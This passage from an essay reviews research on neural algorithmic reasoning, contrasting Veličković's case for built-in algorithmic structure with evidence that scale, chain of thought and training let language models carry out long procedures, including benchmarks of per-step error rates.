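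Monoids are the basis of Veličković's work on networks whose results do not depend on when messages arrive. Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, illustrate the condition for this with carrying in addition. Suppose a node holds the digit 7 and receives 5, then 9. The 5 makes 12, so the node keeps 2 and passes on a carry of 1. The 9 makes 11, so it keeps 1 and passes on another carry of 1. If the node had received 14 all at once, it would have reached 21, kept 1 and passed on a carry of 2, which is the same total. Writing $\delta_m(s)$ for the carry from a node that holds $s$ and receives $m$, the condition is

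$$\delta_{m+n}(s) = \delta_m(s) + \delta_n\big((s+m) \bmod 10\big).$$

The team then compared three GNN designs on the thirty CLRS-30 tasks, with six random seeds.

| Design | Combines messages by | Updates a node by | The result does not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Sum | Learned function | The order of messages |
| Max-max | Maximum | Maximum | The order of messages, or repeated updates |
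| Log-semiring | Maximum | Maximum | The order of messages, repeated updates or (approximately) repeated sending |

The log-semiring design also restricts how a node computes its messages. The model for this is Bellman-Ford, where a node can pass on a distance before it has found the best one, because

$$\min(a,b) + w = \min(a+w,\ b+w).$$

A late improvement produces another message, and the final answer is the same. In his Copenhagen slides, Veličković compares this type of layer to solving several path-finding problems in parallel.

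The log-semiring design did best overall out of distribution, and the basic design did worst. On Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search, both designs that used a maximum did much better than the basic one, but this is weak evidence for the theory because earlier work had already found that a maximum helps. The advantage of log-semiring over max-max is better evidence, although the network meets the mathematical condition only approximately because the exact version was harder to train. All three designs used simplified linear functions to keep the comparison clean, so the ranking does not show that the new design would beat the best existing GNNs.

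In *Filter Equivariant Functions*, Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), including Veličković, studied functions that turn one list into another and asked when short examples determine a function's output on long lists. Their condition is that deleting items by value before applying the function gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. For example, reversing [2, 4, 3] gives [3, 4, 2], and deleting the 4 then leaves [3, 2]. Deleting the 4 first leaves [2, 3], which also reverses to [3, 2].

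Reversal also ignores what the items are. Given this property and the deletion condition, a single example with two items determines the function for lists of every length, because it determines the order of every pair. Sorting also meets the deletion condition, but it depends on the items' values, so determining it takes more than one example.

A function that meets the theory's condition can only output items that were in its input, which rules out addition, multiplication and computing path lengths. Lewis and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, so they report no measured gain. They also expect the condition to be hard to build into a network, because standard methods for symmetries assume that every operation has an inverse.

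In a 2024 position paper, Veličković and five co-authors proposed category theory as a single framework for designing neural networks. They wanted it to connect the constraints a network should satisfy with the operations that implement it, and they showed that it reproduces known designs such as recurrent networks.

In *Tensor Species*, a set of slides from the following February, Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the difficulties. They believe abstract mathematics can inform new architectures, "even though history suggests otherwise". Ideas from ordinary programming can require too much memory in a neural network. Storing two pieces of data takes twice the memory of one, but the corresponding operation on two vectors of 1,000 numbers produces a million numbers, and on three it produces a billion. They also note that nobody seems to have a good purely algebraic theory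 of attention, the operation such a theory would most need to cover to improve language models.

### "Why not just run the algorithm?"

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning have begun to press this question themselves. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, He, Nerem and colleagues (2026), who thank Veličković for feedback on the paper, want every paper in the field to answer it with evidence. They find few guarantees about whether these networks are correct, when they generalise or how they fail. They think a learned substitute is hard to justify where a classical method is already efficient and its answers are easy to verify, or where a high-stakes decision needs a certificate that the answer is right. TransNAR's thirty tasks have clean inputs and efficient known algorithms, so a classical program is the better tool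 for them.

He and colleagues also say the approach should have an advantage when inputs are noisy or incomplete, as when a system has to infer a graph from raw data. They also expect an advantage when the goal is hard to write down and has to be learned from examples or people's preferences, as in chip design. A third case is when problems resemble one another, like daily deliveries in one region, so a network can learn patterns that a general-purpose algorithm doesn't use.

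Another possible advantage is end-to-end training, in which all parts of a system learn together from its final errors. Suppose a neural network estimates travel times from traffic data and an ordinary algorithm then picks the route. A slight change in an estimate usually leaves the route unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the estimate. If a neural network also finds the route, small changes in the estimates do affect its output, and the whole system can learn.

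Other methods can also provide that signal. Some estimate how an ordinary algorithm's output would respond to changes in its input, which makes it possible to train the rest of the system without replacing the algorithm. He and colleagues suggest a direct comparison on maps from the video game Warcraft. In the existing test, a network looks at an image of the map and predicts the cost of crossing each patch of terrain, and a standard algorithm finds the cheapest path. They ask whether a GNN that aggregates with a maximum would do better in the algorithm's place. This would test the algorithmic bottleneck argument on the kind of raw input it was meant for. He and colleagues still treat the question as open five years after Veličković and Blundell made that argument. They say that the effects of neural algorithmic reasoning on training language models are "currently not well explored".

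## Can scale and chain of thought do without built-in algorithms?

A program that multiplies two numbers takes more steps when the numbers are longer. With the schoolbook method, the number of single-digit multiplications grows with the square of the numbers' length. But a transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Veličković calls this "one recipe for failure as inputs get larger". He points out that a leading model may do hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce one token, yet fail to multiply two fairly small numbers.

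Chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, loosens the limit because the network runs again for each extra token. Veličković accepts that this lets current systems cope. But he calls such methods "patches that might help for a particular class of problems" and says they then fail on another because computational problems are so varied.

No prominent critic seems to have answered Veličković by name. The case against his view comes mostly from people working on related questions, such as whether researchers should build knowledge into AI systems at all, and how many steps a model can carry out without a mistake.

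### What one pass can compute

The fixed budget is an obstacle for some problems, but multiplication is a poor example. Longer numbers take up more tokens, which the network processes in parallel, so the total work in a pass grows with the input. Only the number of operations it can do in sequence stays fixed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) say in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper.

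Theorists compare a single pass through a transformer to a circuit of fixed depth whose gates can each take in many values and count them. The problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size make up the class TC⁰. Multiplication is in this class because a circuit can compute all the digit products at once and add them in a fixed number of rounds. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying numbers of any length in one pass, but it doesn't show that one would learn to do so in training.

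Tasks in which every step depends on the last are harder to compress. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a series of rearrangements. If a standard conjecture holds, no fixed-depth circuit can do this for every sequence of rearrangements. He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems, with 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved the problems at every length. When the researchers erased these written results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models that wrote nothing, or wrote fewer steps than there were rearrangements, failed on long sequences.

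In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the written steps add. Their results also depend on standard conjectures.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, but still not whether one node of a directed graph can reach another |
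| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a classical algorithm solves in polynomial time |

The last row covers all thirty algorithms in CLRS-30, so in principle a transformer that writes enough steps needs no extra component. But the proof relies on attention heads that can give irrelevant tokens zero weight, which softmax never does, so it doesn't address the weakness that Veličković and his co-authors identified. Writing out the steps may also take too much computation. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million of them for an input of 1,000 items, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is "likely intractable in practice".

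A transformer that can represent a procedure may still not learn it. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study an idealised learner that sees correct written working up to some length and picks the simplest model that fits it. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position labels, this learner can reliably extend its working to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰. The extra power shown in the lower rows of the table therefore disappears when the model has to generalise from shorter examples.

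One reason is that a long chain of thought often updates the same variable many times. If the text sets x to 3, then to 5, then back to 3, the model must find the latest entry among several similar ones. Kraus and colleagues avoid this by recording changes ("3 to 5", "5 to 3") instead of values. The current value is then the one that x has entered once more than it has left, which a model can find by counting. They also give each memory location its own label, with new labels for larger problems. They prove that, with both techniques, the idealised learner can extend any algorithm to longer inputs. In their experiments, the new formats helped small transformers handle longer problems and improved the results of existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

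This partly supports Veličković. Ordinary chain of thought was not enough, and someone had to supply structure that suited the computation. But they supplied it in the text, without changing the transformer.

### Can training find the procedure?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case against building structure in. He looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that relies on what its designers know. Sutton lists symmetries, the starting point of Veličković's own approach, among the things that researchers should not build in. Sutton would build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

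Language models may be a less pure example of this lesson than they seem. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that they work because of the scale of human data, not just computation. That data includes many explanations of long multiplication. A model that learns to multiply from them has not discovered the algorithm through computing power alone, although nobody had to build it into the network.

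The closest thing to a direct reply comes from a speaker on the podcast who appears to be Taco Cohen, one of Veličković's co-authors on geometric deep learning. He says that a properly taught language model can learn addition "up to some failure of its memory", much as a person sometimes forgets a digit or a carry. The producers edited this remark into the episode, so he may not have been responding to Veličković. The remark is also close to Veličković's definition of reasoning, which allows mistakes. They seem to disagree about whether ordinary training is enough to teach the procedure, but only modestly, since the speaker also thinks that some "very high level priors" are probably a good idea and perhaps necessary.

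There is evidence that training can produce algorithm-like symbolic processing that nobody built into the architecture. *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition* (Chua, 2026) summarises a talk by Taylor Webb of the Université de Montréal, whose team examined the attention heads of models such as Llama 3. Some heads represented abstract relations between items, others continued a pattern of such relations, and others retrieved the word that fit the pattern.

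Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced a learned procedure in more detail. The three models they studied represent each number as a point on a spiral that winds round at several speeds. One winding repeats every 10 numbers and tracks the last digit, and another repeats every 2 and tracks whether the number is odd or even. To add, the models combine the two numbers' positions, rather like adding hours on a clock. When the researchers moved a number to another point on the spiral, the answer changed accordingly. The best model got 98 per cent of sums right, but the numbers went only from 0 to 99. The finding shows that training can produce an algorithm, but this one may not work on longer numbers, so its robustness remains unproven.

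Better training can also make a model use a procedure it has seen only occasionally. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers learned multiplication from examples, only some of which included the schoolbook working. When 10 or 25 per cent of the examples included it, the models' preferred answers were almost always wrong after ordinary training. Some models did produce correct answers when made to choose at random, about as often as the working appeared in the data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then raised accuracy to 100 per cent, apparently by teaching the models to write out the working every time.

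In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a standard transformer on short problems, have it attempt slightly harder ones, train it on its own solutions and repeat. They report "extreme length generalization" on arithmetic, and further gains on mazes and string manipulation, without changing the architecture. Wrong solutions can enter the training data and cause more wrong solutions, which they call an error avalanche. They reduce this risk by discarding answers of suspicious length and keeping those on which several models agree. These results are the strongest experimental challenge to the idea that length generalisation needs new layers. But the carefully graded problems and filters are also a form of structure, and Veličković allows for structure that comes from training.

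### Slips, or no procedure?

Cohen's comparison with human slips can be tested in the same way as the multiplication scores, by checking whether accuracy falls faster than a steady rate of slips would explain.

The most publicised experiment on this question, reported in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), tested models on puzzles of increasing size, but it did not show whether they failed because they made slips or because they lacked a procedure. Models that wrote long reasoning did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both eventually scored zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, performance fell sharply beyond about eight discs.

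However, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would solve eight discs (255 moves) 77 per cent of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36 per cent and twelve discs (4,095 moves) 2 per cent. A constant error rate per move therefore looks like a collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of discs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that long answers ran into output limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that models wrote much less once a puzzle was too big for them, which slips do not explain. The Claude-written reply interprets this as some awareness of their limits. Veličković wants models to have such awareness, but also to tell the user about their limits.

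Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system divided the work among many agents and had them vote on each step. Language models can therefore supply the steps of a very long procedure, but here people decided how to divide the work and use voting to correct errors. The system is closer to the hybrids Veličković praises than to a model reasoning alone.

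In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long a single model can keep working accurately. They gave it a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99, and then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. The model only had to look up numbers and add them, with no planning. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The right-hand column gives the error rate per step that would produce that result if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

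| Model | Longest list | Implied rate of slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models could write out their reasoning. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100.

The case for scale rests on a simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it reaches a success rate $s$ on tasks of length

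$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of short questions lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that one mistake doesn't lead to another. Sinha and colleagues found this was false for models that answer directly. When they planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less susceptible. Planted errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Architecture also seemed to matter, since a model that combined standard attention with a different design for long inputs outperformed larger models that used only standard attention.

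In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked five DeepSeek models, all of which wrote out their reasoning, to add lists of up to 500 numbers between 0 and 100. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew, as it would if the models made errors at a steady rate. The length over which accuracy decayed rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Cohen's description fits this task well. But the largest model had 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its decay length was only 14 times as long. At that rate, doubling the length takes about 2.7 times the parameters. These were older, fairly small models from one family, so the figures may not carry over to current ones.

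Other errors look less like slips. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard scrambling function, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. With one provider, the model finished 34 runs and got the right result in 21 of them. Another 71 runs produced no result, so it succeeded in a fifth of the total. Seven of the long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. Random slips would probably occur at different points, so skipping the same eight rounds each time suggests that the model had lost track of the procedure at a particular point.

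### Different tasks, different limits

Veličković's word "patches" implies that written reasoning should work much better on some kinds of problem than on others of similar length. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests this with five models on three kinds of problem, each with 5 to 50 steps. The best models kept their accuracy per step above 92 per cent throughout when tracking positions in space and following symbolic pointers. When inferring relations from other relations (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C), every model's performance had collapsed by five steps. The best model's accuracy was 86.3 per cent per step, which gives it slightly less than an even chance of completing five steps without an error. Across the benchmark, 14.5 per cent of correct answers came from working that departed from the expected reasoning, so a correct answer does not always show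 that the model followed the right procedure.

Yet small models can follow some long chains of inference. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models chains of rules of the form "if P, then Q". Most had perfect or near-perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and all five models tuned to give short, direct answers still had perfect accuracy at 128. The two benchmarks differ in more than the type of inference, but together they suggest, as Veličković's view predicts, that the number of steps is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

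Newer models are closing some of these gaps without any known algorithmic component. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40 per cent on the longest logical proofs, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect. Mohsenvand's perfect scores on 20-digit multiplication also suggest this.

Performance still declines on harder tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (working inside the coding agent Claude Code) scored only about a fifth of what they had on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked inside a coding agent, Codex CLI. The model was the same, so the software around it accounts for the difference.

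### The mathematics of 2026

By late 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that language models are incapable of deep reasoning. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, using only additions and multiplications, takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

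Veličković's claim is about consistency, which these achievements do not measure. FrontierMath consists of many different problems rather than one problem at increasing sizes. A model needs only one correct proof to settle an open question, and it may fail any number of times first.

These results also don't show what a network can do by itself. When Epoch AI first tested models on FrontierMath in 2024, it let them run Python code, and if Astra had the same help, its score is partly due to the tool. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A Lean version establishes that a proof is correct, but not whether the model used Lean during its search or only translated the finished argument. If it used Lean to reject bad attempts, the proofs would follow the pattern of AlphaGeometry.

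A proof can also cover matrices of every size at once, so the model that writes it does not have to calculate with a large one. Similarly, a model could write a multiplication program, prove it correct and run it on numbers of any length. It would then answer consistently even if it could not multiply those numbers in its own chain of thought.
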